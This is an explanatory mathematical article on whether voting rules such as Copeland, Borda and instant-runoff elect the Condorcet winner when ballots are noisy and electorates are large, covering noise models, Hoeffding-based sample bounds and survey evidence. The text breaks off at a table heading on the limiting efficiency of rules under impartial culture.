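# Whether voting rules select the Condorcet winner when votes are noisy and the electorate is large

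## What is being asked when votes are noisy?

Majority rule is enough to decide an election between two candidates. With three or more, "the majority's choice" can mean several things, and two eighteenth-century French scholars, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, disagreed about which meaning an election should follow. Condorcet proposed comparing the candidates two at a time and electing whoever beats each of the others. Voting theorists now call that candidate the Condorcet winner.

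Most of the theory takes the ballots as given. Real ballots are partly random because a voter may misjudge a candidate or change her mind in the booth, a machine may record the wrong name, or a pollster may reach only some of the people. In a large electorate, these effects sometimes cancel out and the Condorcet winner is elected, but in other cases a larger electorate makes the wrong result more certain. Telling these cases apart requires being fairly careful about what "the Condorcet winner" means when ballots are random.

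### Margins, winners and cycles

A ranking orders all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. The pairwise margin of a over b, written m(a,b), is the share of voters who rank a above b minus the share who rank b above a. It runs from -1 to 1, and m(b,a) is -m(a,b). A Condorcet winner is a candidate with a positive margin over every rival.

Here is a population of voters with three candidates, A, B and C, to which the argument will keep returning.

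| Share of the population | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | A-B-C |
| 35% | C-B-A |
| 15% | B-A-C |
| 10% | B-C-A |

The last three groups, 60% of the population, rank B above A, so B's margin over A is 0.60 - 0.40 = 0.20. Everyone except the C-B-A group ranks B above C, so B's margin over C is 0.65 - 0.35 = 0.30. B is therefore the Condorcet winner. But only a quarter of the population ranks B first, fewer than rank A or C first, so B loses under both plurality and instant-runoff voting.

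Some populations have no Condorcet winner for a voting rule to select. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives the standard example of three voters whose rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preference is cyclic even though each voter's ranking is coherent.

### Nine voting rules

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, sets out compact definitions of the standard rules that take rankings as input. Nine of them matter here. Four look only at where candidates stand on the ballots, either once or in successive rounds:

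- Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places.
- Instant-runoff voting eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, passes those ballots to the next surviving candidate on each, and repeats until one candidate remains.
- Borda, with m candidates, gives m-1 points for a first place, m-2 for a second and so on down to 0 for a last place, and elects the highest total.
- Veto elects the candidate with the fewest last places.

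The other five use the head-to-head contests:

- Copeland elects the candidate who wins the most contests.
- Minimax (Durand's "maximin") compares candidates by their worst head-to-head result and elects the one whose worst result is best.
- Kemeny finds the ranking of all the candidates that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots, and elects its top candidate.
- Schulze measures a chain of contests from one candidate to another by the support in its weakest link, and elects a candidate whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.
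- Ranked pairs goes through the contests from the most lopsided to the closest, locks in each result unless it would complete a cycle with those already locked, and elects the candidate whom nobody beats in the final list.

Plurality, Borda and veto are positional scoring rules, which give points for each position and elect the candidate with the highest total. The five pairwise rules are Condorcet-consistent, meaning that they elect the candidate who beats every rival on the ballots whenever there is one. Copeland elects her because she wins every contest and no rival can. Minimax elects her because her worst result is a win, while every rival has lost to her. Kemeny ranks her first because swapping her with anyone ranked immediately above her reduces the number of disagreements with the ballots. Under Schulze and ranked pairs, any chain that leads back to her ends in a contest that she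 won, so its last link is too weak to displace her.

Plurality, instant-runoff, Borda and veto have no such guarantee, and people have long disputed whether that counts against them. In a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example with 21 voters and four candidates, candidate C beats all three rivals, but beats B by only 11 votes to 10. B beats another candidate by 21 to 0, and Borda elects B with 44 points to C's 38. Donald Saari and Michael Dummett are among those who defend the Borda winner in such cases. Saari argues that groups of voters whose rankings form a perfect cycle should cancel out, and that the remaining voters should decide. One can determine mathematically whether a given rule elects the Condorcet winner without taking a side in this dispute about what an election is for.

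### Three Condorcet winners

Once chance enters, there are three sets of preferences in play, and each can have its own Condorcet winner.

The true Condorcet winner is the candidate who beats every rival on the voters' preferences before any noise. The expected Condorcet winner is the candidate whose expected pairwise margin μ(a,b), the average margin over all the randomness in the votes, is positive against every rival. The ballot Condorcet winner beats every rival on the ballots actually cast. Any of the three may fail to exist. For example, if a quarter of the votes are expected to be A-B-C, a quarter B-A-C and an eighth each of the other four rankings, A and B tie in expectation, so there is no expected Condorcet winner. *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* (Xia, 2021) uses this example to show that one can calculate margins from a probability distribution just as one does from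 a pile of ballots.

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) uses a similar layering. It starts from each candidate's actual value to each voter, derives the probability that a random voter ranks one candidate above another, and treats the observed share of ballots with that ranking as a third quantity. As voters are added, the observed shares converge to the probabilities, but the probabilities need not converge to the underlying preferences.

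The question of whether a rule selects the Condorcet winner in a large electorate with noisy votes combines three questions, which have different kinds of answers.

Whether the ballots match the expected votes depends on how many ballots there are. Suppose five ballots drawn from the population above are three A-B-C, one C-B-A and one B-A-C. Then A beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 4 to 1, so A is the ballot Condorcet winner although B is the expected one. With a million independent ballots, such a mismatch is practically impossible. By the law of large numbers, the share of each ranking approaches its expected share as the number of ballots grows, so the ballots approach the expected profile, the list of those expected shares.

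Whether the expected Condorcet winner is elected depends on the voting rule. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, relies on an argument that also works here. If a rule behaves the same way on the expected profile and on every profile close enough to it, then the probability that it behaves that way on the real ballots tends to one as voters are added. Durand uses this to study strategic voting, but it applies equally well to the question of who wins. It also means that if a rule elects the wrong candidate on the expected profile by a clear gap, adding voters makes that mistake more certain.

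Whether the expected votes match the true preferences depends on the noise. If errors push voters towards one candidate, or affect some voters more than others, even a perfect count of infinitely many ballots may show a majority that does not exist in the true preferences.

A rule is sure to find the true Condorcet winner in a large electorate if all three answers are yes. It could also succeed when an answer is no, if a mistake by the rule happened to undo a distortion in the votes, but that would be unreliable.

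### Three models of noise

Noise can mean two different things. In one tradition, there is a fact to find out, and the ballots are evidence about it. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (2021), for instance, treats each ballot as a noisy estimate of a single correct alternative that nobody knows. In the other tradition, voters want different things, and noise is the gap between what each voter wants and what she marks on the ballot. The same mathematics covers both, with the noise around either one shared ranking or each voter's own.

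Uniform noise is the crudest model. With a fixed probability q, a ranking drawn at random from all possible rankings replaces the voter's own. A random ranking puts a above b exactly half the time, so the replaced ballots contribute nothing to any margin on average, and

μ(a,b) = (1 - q) · m(a,b).

In the running example, q = 0.5 would halve B's margins to 0.10 and 0.15. The margins keep their signs for every q below 1. At q = 1 only the random rankings remain and every expected margin is zero, a limiting case called impartial culture.

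Durand's two papers use a special case called the Perturbed Culture, which Williamson and Sargent introduced in 1967. All voters begin with the same reference ranking, and each keeps it with probability θ, which is 1 - q in the notation above. With three candidates and θ = 0.1, the reference ranking has an expected share of 25% and the other five have 15% each. Every candidate then has a small expected margin of 0.10 over each candidate below her in the reference ranking.

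Mallows noise makes small errors more likely than large ones. Each ranking has a weight of φᵈ, where φ is between 0 and 1 and d is the number of candidate pairs that it orders differently from the reference ranking. The table shows the whole model for three candidates with the reference ranking A-B-C. The weights in the third column add up to 1 + 2φ + 2φ² + φ³, and dividing each weight by this sum gives the ranking's probability.

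| Ranking | Pairs that differ from A-B-C | Weight | Probability at φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 0 | 1 | 0.381 |
| A-C-B | 1 | φ | 0.190 |
| B-A-C | 1 | φ | 0.190 |
| B-C-A | 2 | φ² | 0.095 |
| C-A-B | 2 | φ² | 0.095 |
| C-B-A | 3 | φ³ | 0.048 |

At φ = 0 every voter casts the reference ranking, and at φ = 1 all six rankings are equally likely. In between, the expected margin is larger for candidates further apart in the reference ranking. At φ = 0.5, A's expected margin over B and B's over C are both 0.33, while A's over C is 0.52. A's margin over C is larger because any ranking with C above A disagrees with the reference on at least two pairs.

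*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) traces Mallows noise to Condorcet's work of 1785, in which every voter has a fixed probability p of ordering each pair of candidates correctly. If a voter judges each pair separately and starts again whenever her judgements form a cycle, each wrongly ordered pair multiplies the probability of her ranking by (1 - p)/p. This is Mallows noise with φ = (1 - p)/p. The table above corresponds to p = 2/3.

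*Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) describes the Mallows model as "perhaps the poster child" for a broader assumption, that shocks to a voter should not change her opinion drastically. That is plausible for a voter with settled views, and much more plausible than uniform noise, under which she is as likely to reverse her whole ranking as to swap her last two choices. Voters need not all share the same reference ranking. In some of its simulations, *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) splits the electorate into two groups, with one group's reference ranking the reverse of the other's. If each voter's own ranking is her reference, Mallows noise no longer shrinks all margins in the same proportion and can even reverse one, because it is more likely to swap a and b on a ballot that ranks a directly above b than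 on one that ranks other candidates between them.

The random utility model starts a step earlier, with how much each voter values each candidate. The voter adds a random error to each value and ranks the candidates by the results. Alipour and Goyal work with errors from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, which leads to an especially simple version called the Plackett-Luce model. If a voter values X at u and Z at v, on a scale from 0 to 1, she ranks X above Z with probability

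1 / (1 + e^(-β(u - v))),

where a higher β means less noise. Take β = 5. A voter who values X at 0.8 and Z at 0.5 gets the pair the right way round about 82% of the time. If the gap is only 0.05, the figure is 56%, hardly better than a coin toss. Mallows noise has no place for such a difference, because a ranking shows the order of a voter's preferences and hides how strong they are. In the random utility model a lukewarm majority loses more of its votes to error than a committed minority does.

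All three models usually assume that voters' errors are independent. Xia lets the underlying preferences be correlated in any way and keeps only the noise independent, which he calls a standard assumption. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* calls it a strong one that is hard to relax. Both descriptions seem right. Independence allows errors to cancel, so much of the mathematics behind the reassuring results depends on it.

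### The two-candidate case

Condorcet also proved the first theorem on the subject, now called the jury theorem. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) states it for two alternatives, one of them better. Each of n voters independently picks the better one with probability p, where p lies strictly between 1/2 and 1. The majority decides, and n is odd so that there are no ties. The probability that the majority is right then increases with n and tends to one.

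Mossel points out that the first half follows from the law of large numbers, which mathematicians already had, and that the second half was Condorcet's real contribution. The second half can be proved by adding two voters to an odd number n. They can change the outcome only if one side led by a single vote and both new voters choose the other. The probability that they correct a wrong majority is p/(1 - p) times the probability that they overturn a right one. This ratio is greater than one exactly when p is greater than 1/2. When p is below 1/2, each new pair of voters makes an error more likely.

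If C were removed from the running example, B against A would be a contest of this type with p = 0.6. A single ballot favours B 60% of the time. A majority favours B 65% of the time with three ballots, 75% with 11, and about 98% with 101.

With two candidates, all nine rules reduce to majority rule, so the choice of rule makes no difference. The assumption that p exceeds 1/2 makes the better alternative's expected margin, 2p - 1, positive, so the expected votes agree with the truth. Of the three questions, only the one about numbers remains, and the theorem answers it. That answer still depends on who votes. In *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, Meir and Ghalme (2025) study voters who stay at home when voting is more trouble than they think their vote is worth. They find a sharp threshold below which the probability that the majority's preferred candidate wins still approaches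 one. Above the threshold, this is no longer guaranteed.

With C back in the race, B must beat both A and C on the same ballots. B fails whenever either the A-B-C voters or the C-B-A voters make up more than half of the sample. In a sample of three, B is the ballot Condorcet winner only about 37% of the time, compared with a 65% chance of beating A alone.

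## How many voters does it take for the expected majority winner to win the count?

The law of large numbers implies that the ballots approach the expected profile as the electorate grows, but it doesn't give a rate. Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality does, and for independent voters it leads in a few lines to a formula for how large the electorate has to be.

### Beating one rival

Let c be the expected Condorcet winner and x a rival. Score each of the n ballots +1 if it ranks c above x and -1 if it ranks x above c. The sum S of the scores is n times the pairwise margin on the ballots, and its expected value is nμ, where μ is short for μ(c,x). Candidate c fails to beat x when S is zero or less, which means S is at least nμ below its expected value.

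Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such a shortfall. In the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, it covers any independent random variables X₁, ..., Xₙ for which Xᵢ always lies between two numbers aᵢ and bᵢ. The probability that their sum exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most

exp(-2t² / Σ(bᵢ - aᵢ)²),

and reversing all the signs gives the same limit for shortfalls. A ballot's score lies between -1 and 1, so each squared range is 4 and the ranges add up to 4n. Setting t = nμ gives

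P(c fails to beat x) ≤ exp(-2n²μ²/4n) = exp(-nμ²/2).

A tie between c and x counts as a failure here. The margin is squared because c's expected lead grows as n, while the random scatter in the count grows only as √n. The lead is therefore about μ√n in units of scatter, and the probability of a deviation that large falls exponentially in its square, μ²n.

The argument also holds when voters differ. If voter i ranks c above x with probability pᵢ, then μ is the average of 2pᵢ - 1 over the electorate. Suppose half the voters rank c above x with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. The average probability is 0.6 and the expected margin is 0.20, so the bound is the same as if every voter had a probability of 0.6, even though half the electorate leans against c. The expected winner is safer in the mixed electorate, because voters who are nearly certain to vote one way add little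 randomness to the count. The variance per ballot is 0.60 in the mixed electorate and 0.96 in the uniform one.

### Beating all of them

To be the ballot Condorcet winner, c must beat all m-1 rivals on the same ballots. These contests are not independent of one another, since a ballot that ranks c last hurts c in every one of them. That turns out not to matter. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, however they are related. Probabilists call this the union bound, and here it gives

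P(c is not the ballot Condorcet winner) ≤ (m - 1) · exp(-nμ²/2),

where μ is now the smallest of c's expected margins. For any fixed μ above zero, the right-hand side shrinks to nothing as n grows. Whenever c does beat everyone on the ballots, a Condorcet-consistent rule has to elect c. So every Condorcet-consistent rule elects the expected Condorcet winner with high probability.

This is the central positive result on the subject, and its proof is surprisingly simple. Copeland, minimax, Kemeny, Schulze and ranked pairs differ in how they break cycles, but the proof doesn't depend on those differences. All five elect c whenever c beats every other candidate head-to-head in the ballots, so one bound on the failure probability covers them jointly. The proof assumes that voters' errors are independent and that the margin stays fixed as the electorate grows. If the margin shrinks quickly enough,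 the extra voters may not help.

In the running example, B's expected margins are 0.20 over A and 0.30 over C. With 200 voters, the bound is exp(-4), or 1.83%, for the contest with A and exp(-9), or 0.01%, for the contest with C. The chance that B is not the ballot Condorcet winner is at most the sum of these, about 1.8%. Uniform noise with q = 0.5 halves both margins, so the same guarantee then requires 800 voters.

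Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) combine Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound in the same way in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* to show when a rule recovers a whole ranking under Mallows noise. Their proof has the exponent 2nμ² instead of the nμ²/2 used above, which is four times too large for a margin that runs from -1 to 1. Correcting it changes only the constant in their result.

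### The size of the electorate

Setting the bound equal to an acceptable risk ε and solving for n gives the number of voters that is sure to be enough:

n ≥ (2/μ²) · ln((m - 1)/ε).

With five candidates, a smallest margin of 0.04 (a 52-48 split) and a risk of 1%, the formula gives 1,250 × ln 400, or 7,490 voters. The table shows the results for other margins and numbers of candidates at the same risk.

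| Smallest expected margin | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 265 | 300 | 425 |
| 0.10 | 1,060 | 1,199 | 1,700 |
| 0.04 | 6,623 | 7,490 | 10,622 |
| 0.01 | 105,967 | 119,830 | 169,940 |

The number of voters needed grows only logarithmically as candidates are added or the risk is reduced. Going from five candidates to fifty adds about 40% to the electorate. With five candidates and a margin of 0.04, cutting the risk from 1% to one in a million raises the number needed from 7,490 to 19,003. The margin has a larger effect, since cutting it to a quarter requires sixteen times as many voters.

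Only the smallest margin matters much, because each rival's contribution to the bound falls exponentially in the square of the expected winner's margin over that rival. With 1,000 voters in the running example, the bound for the contest with A is about two in a billion. The bound for the contest with C, where B's lead is larger, is about 70 billion times smaller, and this ratio grows exponentially with the number of voters. Adding a fourth candidate whom nearly everyone ranked below B would barely change the total bound.

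### How cautious the formula is

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every n and every mixture of voters, and it pays for that generality by overstating the risk. When all voters have the same probability p of ranking c above x, a slightly longer calculation, due in essence to the statistician Herman Chernoff, replaces exp(-nμ²/2) with

(1 - μ²)^(n/2).

This bound is always the smaller of the two, because 1 - μ² is less than exp(-μ²). It also holds when voters differ, with μ again the average. When voters are alike, its exponential rate is the best possible, so any further refinement can lower the bound only by a factor that grows slowly with n. The gain is large only when the margin is large. With ten voters and a margin of 0.9, the bound drops from 1.7% to 0.02%. At a margin of 0.04, the number of voters required with five candidates drops from 7,490 to 7,484.

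Pollsters usually approximate the count with a normal distribution that has mean nμ and variance n(1 - μ²). For 200 voters in the running example, this puts the risk at roughly 0.2%, several times below the guaranteed upper bound of 1.8%. For five candidates, it gives about 4,920 voters at a margin of 0.04 and about 78,800 at 0.01, around two-thirds of the numbers from the formula. The approximation is very accurate for electorates in the thousands with narrow margins, so it is suitable for estimating what will probably happen, but a guarantee requires the formula.

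Nobody knows the expected margins before the count, but the formula can also be applied to the observed margins. Suppose that there is an expected Condorcet winner c, but a different candidate w beats every rival, including c, by 0.04 or more. The observed margin between c and w must then differ from the expected margin by more than 0.04. With 7,490 ballots and five candidates, the chance that this happens for any w is at most 1%. A candidate who wins every contest by at least 0.04 on that many ballots is therefore very probably the expected Condorcet winner, provided one exists.

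### Samples from real surveys

In *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002) took eight national election surveys from the United States, West Germany and France, each with three candidates or parties, and treated each survey as if it were the whole population. They drew 10,000 random samples of each size from each survey and counted how often the sample had the same majority winner as the survey.

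They presented this as a different kind of Condorcet efficiency. The term usually means the probability that a rule elects the ballot Condorcet winner when there is one. That compares two results from the same ballots, so both can be wrong if the sample is unrepresentative. Regenwetter and his co-authors compared the sample with the population it came from, which is the comparison that Hoeffding's inequality concerns.

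| Survey | Winner's smallest margin | Ballots drawn | Samples with the correct winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1996 | 0.25 | 5 | 63% |
| | | 20 | 86% |
| | | 50 | 96% |
| | | 101 | over 99% |
| West Germany, 1976 | 0.02 | 3 | 46% |
| | | 500 | 66% |
| | | 2,000 | 81% |

In the American survey, Bill Clinton led Bob Dole by 0.25 and Ross Perot by 0.44, and a hundred ballots were enough. In the West German survey, the Social Democrats led the Christian Democrats by only 0.02, and samples of 2,000 ballots still produced the wrong winner almost one time in five. A normal approximation with a margin of 0.02 fits these results closely, predicting a 67% chance of the right winner with 500 ballots and 81% with 2,000, though some of that agreement is luck because the margin is rounded. To reduce the risk of a wrong winner to 1% at this margin with three parties, the formula requires 26,492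 ballots. Regenwetter and colleagues likewise warn that a safe sample may need tens of thousands of voters.

The smallest samples matched the majority result most often where people agreed. Among French respondents in 1988 who identified as Communists, 92% put François Mitterrand strictly ahead of both rivals, and he won in more than 99% of samples of three people. At the other extreme, only 8% of respondents to the West German survey held the ranking that the majority contests produced, and samples of three reproduced that ranking 11% of the time.

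Majority cycles, a concern in much of the earlier theory, turned out to be a minor problem. In samples of 20 from the 1996 American survey, a wrong majority winner was more than 13 times as likely as a cycle. Cycles were rare at every sample size and almost never occurred in large samples. Under impartial culture, by contrast, there is no underlying majority preference for a larger sample to reveal.

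The design guarantees independent draws from a fixed population, so the study confirms the mathematics and shows what margins are like in real electorates. It cannot show that actual voters err independently or that the surveys matched their countries. The study draws a parallel with the American presidential election of 2000, where casting, counting and turnout all added noise to a nearly even contest between George W. Bush and Al Gore. The worry in Florida was that the count had reversed the top two candidates, not that there was a majority cycle.

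*On the probabilities of correct or incorrect majority preference relations* (Tsetlin and Regenwetter, 2003) replaced the simulations with analysis, deriving upper and lower bounds on the probability that a sample reproduces the population's majority relation, meaning the result of every pairwise contest. Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues, in *Behavioral Social Choice*, describe bounds of this sort as usually tight. This makes sense for the Condorcet winner alone, because its chance of failing to win the count is at least its chance of losing or tying its closest contest, and at most the sum of its chances of losing or tying each contest. These two bounds are almost equal when one margin is much smaller than the rest.

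### Predicting the winner under other rules

Computer scientists have studied the same question for rules that are not Condorcet-consistent, as a problem about polls. In *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, Bhattacharyya and Dey (2018) asked how many randomly chosen ballots a pollster must read to name the winner of the full election with a given confidence. They assumed nothing about how people vote except that the election is not too close.

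Closeness has to be defined in a way that applies to every rule, so it is measured by the margin of victory, the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to change the winner. Let v be that number as a share of all n ballots. Changing one ballot moves a pairwise margin by at most 2/n, so dislodging a Condorcet winner whose smallest margin is μ takes at least μn/2 changed ballots. Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, v is therefore at least μ/2. The table gives the number of ballots proven sufficient, up to a constant factor, where ε is again the risk of naming the wrong winner.

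| Rule | Ballots that suffice |
|---|---|
| Plurality | ln(1/ε) / v² |
| Borda, veto and other positional scoring rules | ln(m/ε) / v² |
| Minimax | ln(m/ε) / v² |
| Copeland | ln³(m/ε) / v² |
| Instant-runoff | m²(m + ln(1/ε)) / v² |
| Any rule that uses only the share of each ranking | (m!)² ln(m!/ε) / v² |

The sample sizes in the table do not depend on the size of the electorate, so a sample large enough for a town is also large enough for a country with the same margin of victory.

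For plurality, the number of voters needed does not depend on the number of candidates, because the shares of first places add up to one. Only a few candidates can have large shares, and small shares fluctuate little from sample to sample. The number of candidates matters most for instant-runoff. With m candidates, the proof requires estimating the first-place counts for every set of candidates that might survive to some round, which is about 2^m sets. Each count must also be estimated m times more precisely, because small errors in successive rounds can add up and change the winner.

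The last row covers Kemeny, Schulze and ranked pairs. Its factor of (m!)² is about 13 trillion for ten candidates. This is a worst-case bound from a crude argument that estimates the share of every possible ranking separately. When there is a Condorcet winner with a decent margin, the earlier formula applies to all three rules and to Copeland, without the factorials or extra logarithms. Those terms come from having to cover elections with cycles, where the winner can depend on finer details of the ballots.

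The table shows how large a sample must be to agree with the full count under the same rule, whoever that rule elects, so it should not be read as a ranking of the rules. Plurality does well by this measure, yet in the running example it elects A instead of B. Applying Hoeffding's inequality again, this time to first-place votes, shows that with 4,000 ballots A wins under plurality with probability above 99%.

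These results also assume that the pollster knows roughly how close the election is. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (Dey and Narahari, 2015) studies how to estimate this from the sample itself. A sample whose size does not depend on n is enough to estimate the margin to within a fixed share of the electorate, but not to within a fixed percentage of the margin itself, since some elections are decided by a single vote that a sample will usually miss.

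Predicting the winner takes many more sampled ballots when the electorate is divided into districts. *Sampling-Based Winner Prediction in District-Based Elections* (Dey, Kar and Sanyal, 2022) studies elections in which the candidate who carries the most districts wins. Its method samples some districts and then some voters in each. For any method of this type, the total number of ballots grows at least in proportion to 1/v⁴ instead of 1/v², because the lead may be narrow both in the number of districts and within each district. For v = 0.02, 1/v² is 2,500 and 1/v⁴ is 6.25 million.

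Bhattacharyya and Dey proved that no method can reliably find the winner from far fewer ballots than the formula for Condorcet winners requires. They construct m electorates, one for each candidate. In each, the rankings are almost uniformly random, but those with the favoured candidate in the top half are slightly more common, by a factor of 1 + h, and the others slightly less common, by a factor of 1 - h. The favoured candidate then beats every rival by a margin μ of about h/2, so every Condorcet-consistent rule elects that candidate, and so does Borda. Since each electorate has a different winner, finding the winner also identifies the electorate. Each ballot provides at most about h² of information about which electorate it came from, and singling out one of m possibilities takes about ln m. The number of ballots must therefore grow at least in proportion to (ln m)/μ², as the formula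 does.

For two candidates, Dey and colleagues give a lower bound with its constants filled in. In terms of the pairwise margin, any method of prediction needs at least

(1/μ²) · ln(1/(8e√π · ε))

ballots. At a margin of 0.04 and a risk of one in a million, this is 6,353. The formula from Hoeffding's inequality asks for 17,270, less than three times as many, and it achieves this by simply counting the votes.

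## What happens when the expected margins are close to zero?

The number of voters needed for a reliable result grows as 1/μ², where μ is the expected margin per voter. If μ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of voters n grows, the number needed grows in proportion to n, so adding voters does not make the result reliable. If μ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, a large enough electorate does give a reliable result, and if it shrinks faster, the outcome is increasingly left to chance.

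### A margin of c/√n

Suppose that, with n voters, a candidate's expected margin over a rival is c/√n for a fixed c. Her expected lead is then c√n votes. The standard deviation of her lead is close to √n votes, so her expected lead is about c standard deviations however many people vote. By the central limit theorem, the probability that she wins tends to Φ(c), the probability that a standard normal variable is less than c.

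| c | Expected lead among a million voters | Limiting chance of winning the contest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.977 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 0.999 |

When the expected margin is 1/√n (c = 1), the expected leader has about an 84% chance of winning, whether the expected lead is 10 votes among 100 voters, 100 among 10,000 or 1,000 among a million. If the margin shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, this chance tends to 100%, and if the margin shrinks faster, it tends to 50%. The exponential bound for fixed margins still holds but is too loose to be useful. At c = 1, it limits the risk of failure to 61%, while the actual risk tends to 16%.

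The West German survey of 1976 is a case of this kind, with c = 0.89 for samples of 2,000 ballots.

### Several close contests at once

A ballot Condorcet winner has to win all her contests on the same ballots. If her expected margin over each rival j is cⱼ/√n, the limiting probability that she does so is

P(Zⱼ > -cⱼ for every rival j),

where each Zⱼ is a standard normal variable. These variables are correlated, because every ballot counts in all the contests.

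With three candidates, each ballot again scores +1 or -1 in each of A's two contests. The two scores are equal if the ballot ranks A first or last and opposite if it ranks A in the middle. When the expected margins are close to zero, the correlation between the scores is therefore 1 - 2t, where t is the expected share of ballots that rank A in the middle.

The correlation between a candidate's margins can matter a great deal. Suppose half the ballots are expected to be A-B-C and half C-B-A. B's expected margin against each rival is zero, but the correlation between her two margins is -1, since every ballot that helps her against one rival hurts her against the other. B can never beat both, and with an odd number of voters either A or C is always the Condorcet winner.

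The running example reaches the borderline if the noise is heavy enough. Uniform noise with q = 0.99 cuts B's margins to 0.002 over A and 0.003 over C. Almost all the ballots are then random, and a random ballot has B in the middle a third of the time, so the correlation is close to 1/3. Leaving ties aside, the normal approximation gives these results:

| Voters | c against A | c against C | B beats A | B is the ballot Condorcet winner |
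|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 250,000 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With 10,000 voters B usually fails, and with a million she almost always succeeds. If the level of noise stays fixed, a growing electorate eventually leaves the borderline range.

Uncertainty about the winner persists as the electorate grows only if an expected margin is exactly zero. In *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari proved a general limit for a candidate's chance of being the ballot Condorcet winner when voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution. A rival she beats in expectation does not affect the limit, and a rival who beats her in expectation makes it zero. Otherwise, the limit is the probability that the normal variables for the tied rivals are all positive. In Xia's example, where A and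 B tie in expectation and both beat C, A and B each have a limiting probability of one half.

### Impartial culture with three candidates

Under impartial culture c is zero in every contest, at every size of electorate. Two standard normal variables with correlation ρ are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). With three candidates ρ is 1/3, and each candidate is the ballot Condorcet winner with a limiting probability of 0.304. Two candidates cannot both be the Condorcet winner, so the probabilities add up, and the probability that there is one tends to

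3 · [1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π)] ≈ 0.912.

In the other 8.8% of elections the majority preference is cyclic.

Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) worked out how quickly the probability approaches this limit in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*. Their formula has a correction term proportional to 1/√n that is negative when the number of voters n is even, because two candidates can then tie and a tie is not a win. The term is zero when n is odd. With three candidates and an even n, it lowers the probability by about 1.2/√n. The probability is already 0.91 with 101 voters, but it is only about 0.80 with 100 voters and still 0.90 with 10,000.

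Their method also covers margins that stay away from zero, where the probability of error instead falls exponentially as voters are added. Under Mallows noise with φ = 0.5 and the reference ranking A-B-C, for example, the probability that A is not the ballot Condorcet winner falls by about 6% with each extra voter and is roughly 0.03% with 101 voters. Nearly all of that risk comes from A's contest with B, her closest rival.

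### Adding candidates

Pittel (2025), in *On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner*, uses a construction that makes the effect of more candidates easier to see. Every voter gives each candidate an independent random number between 0 and 1 and ranks the candidates from the lowest number to the highest, which produces a uniformly random ranking. Now fix the numbers that one candidate received. Her contests become independent of one another, because each depends on a different rival's numbers. She wins each of them with probability Φ(y), where y measures how well the voters placed her overall. In a large electorate y is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/2. With m candidates, the probability that there is a ballot Condorcet winner therefore tends to

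m · ∫ Φ(y)^(m-1) · e^(-y²)/√π dy,

with the integral taken over all values of y. Evaluating it gives the following limits.

| Candidates | Limiting probability of a ballot Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.912 |
| 4 | 0.825 |
| 5 | 0.749 |
| 7 | 0.631 |
| 10 | 0.511 |
| 20 | 0.319 |
| 100 | 0.089 |

Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari proved that the limit falls with every added candidate and tends to zero. Pittel's contribution is to let the candidates and the voters increase together. The integral remains accurate as long as n is much larger than m⁴, and the probability is then at most of the order of

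√(ln m) · ln(ln m) / m + m²/√n.

The condition is demanding because m⁴ is 10,000 for ten candidates and 100 million for a hundred. Pittel leaves open whether a smaller electorate would be enough.

At the opposite extreme, where a small group of fixed size chooses among many options, Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found that the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls in proportion to m^(-(k-1)/k), with 2k - 1 voters and m options. For three voters it is about 2.78/√m, and for five it falls as m^(-2/3).

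Sauermann showed that a Condorcet winner is least likely when each voter picks at random from the m rankings that make up one perfect cycle, such as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Some earlier work had treated impartial culture as the worst case. With three candidates and 101 voters, the cyclic electorate has a ballot Condorcet winner less than 0.1% of the time. In expectation, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by 1/3 each, so the margins are not close to zero and more voters make the cycle more certain. For three candidates, impartial culture is the worst case only among electorates whose expected margins contain no cycle, a result that Sauermann credits to Tsetlin and colleagues.

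### Condorcet efficiency at a tie

When a ballot Condorcet winner exists under impartial culture, the Condorcet-consistent rules elect her by definition. For the other rules, *The Significant Impact of Abstentions on Election Outcomes* (Gehrlein and Lepelley, 2018) gives limiting efficiencies with three candidates. The calculation uses A's margins over B and C and her leads over them in points. In a large electorate these four quantities are jointly normal. Three times the probability that all four are positive is the probability that the rule elects a Condorcet winner. Dividing this by 0.912, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists, gives the efficiency.

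| Rule | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture |
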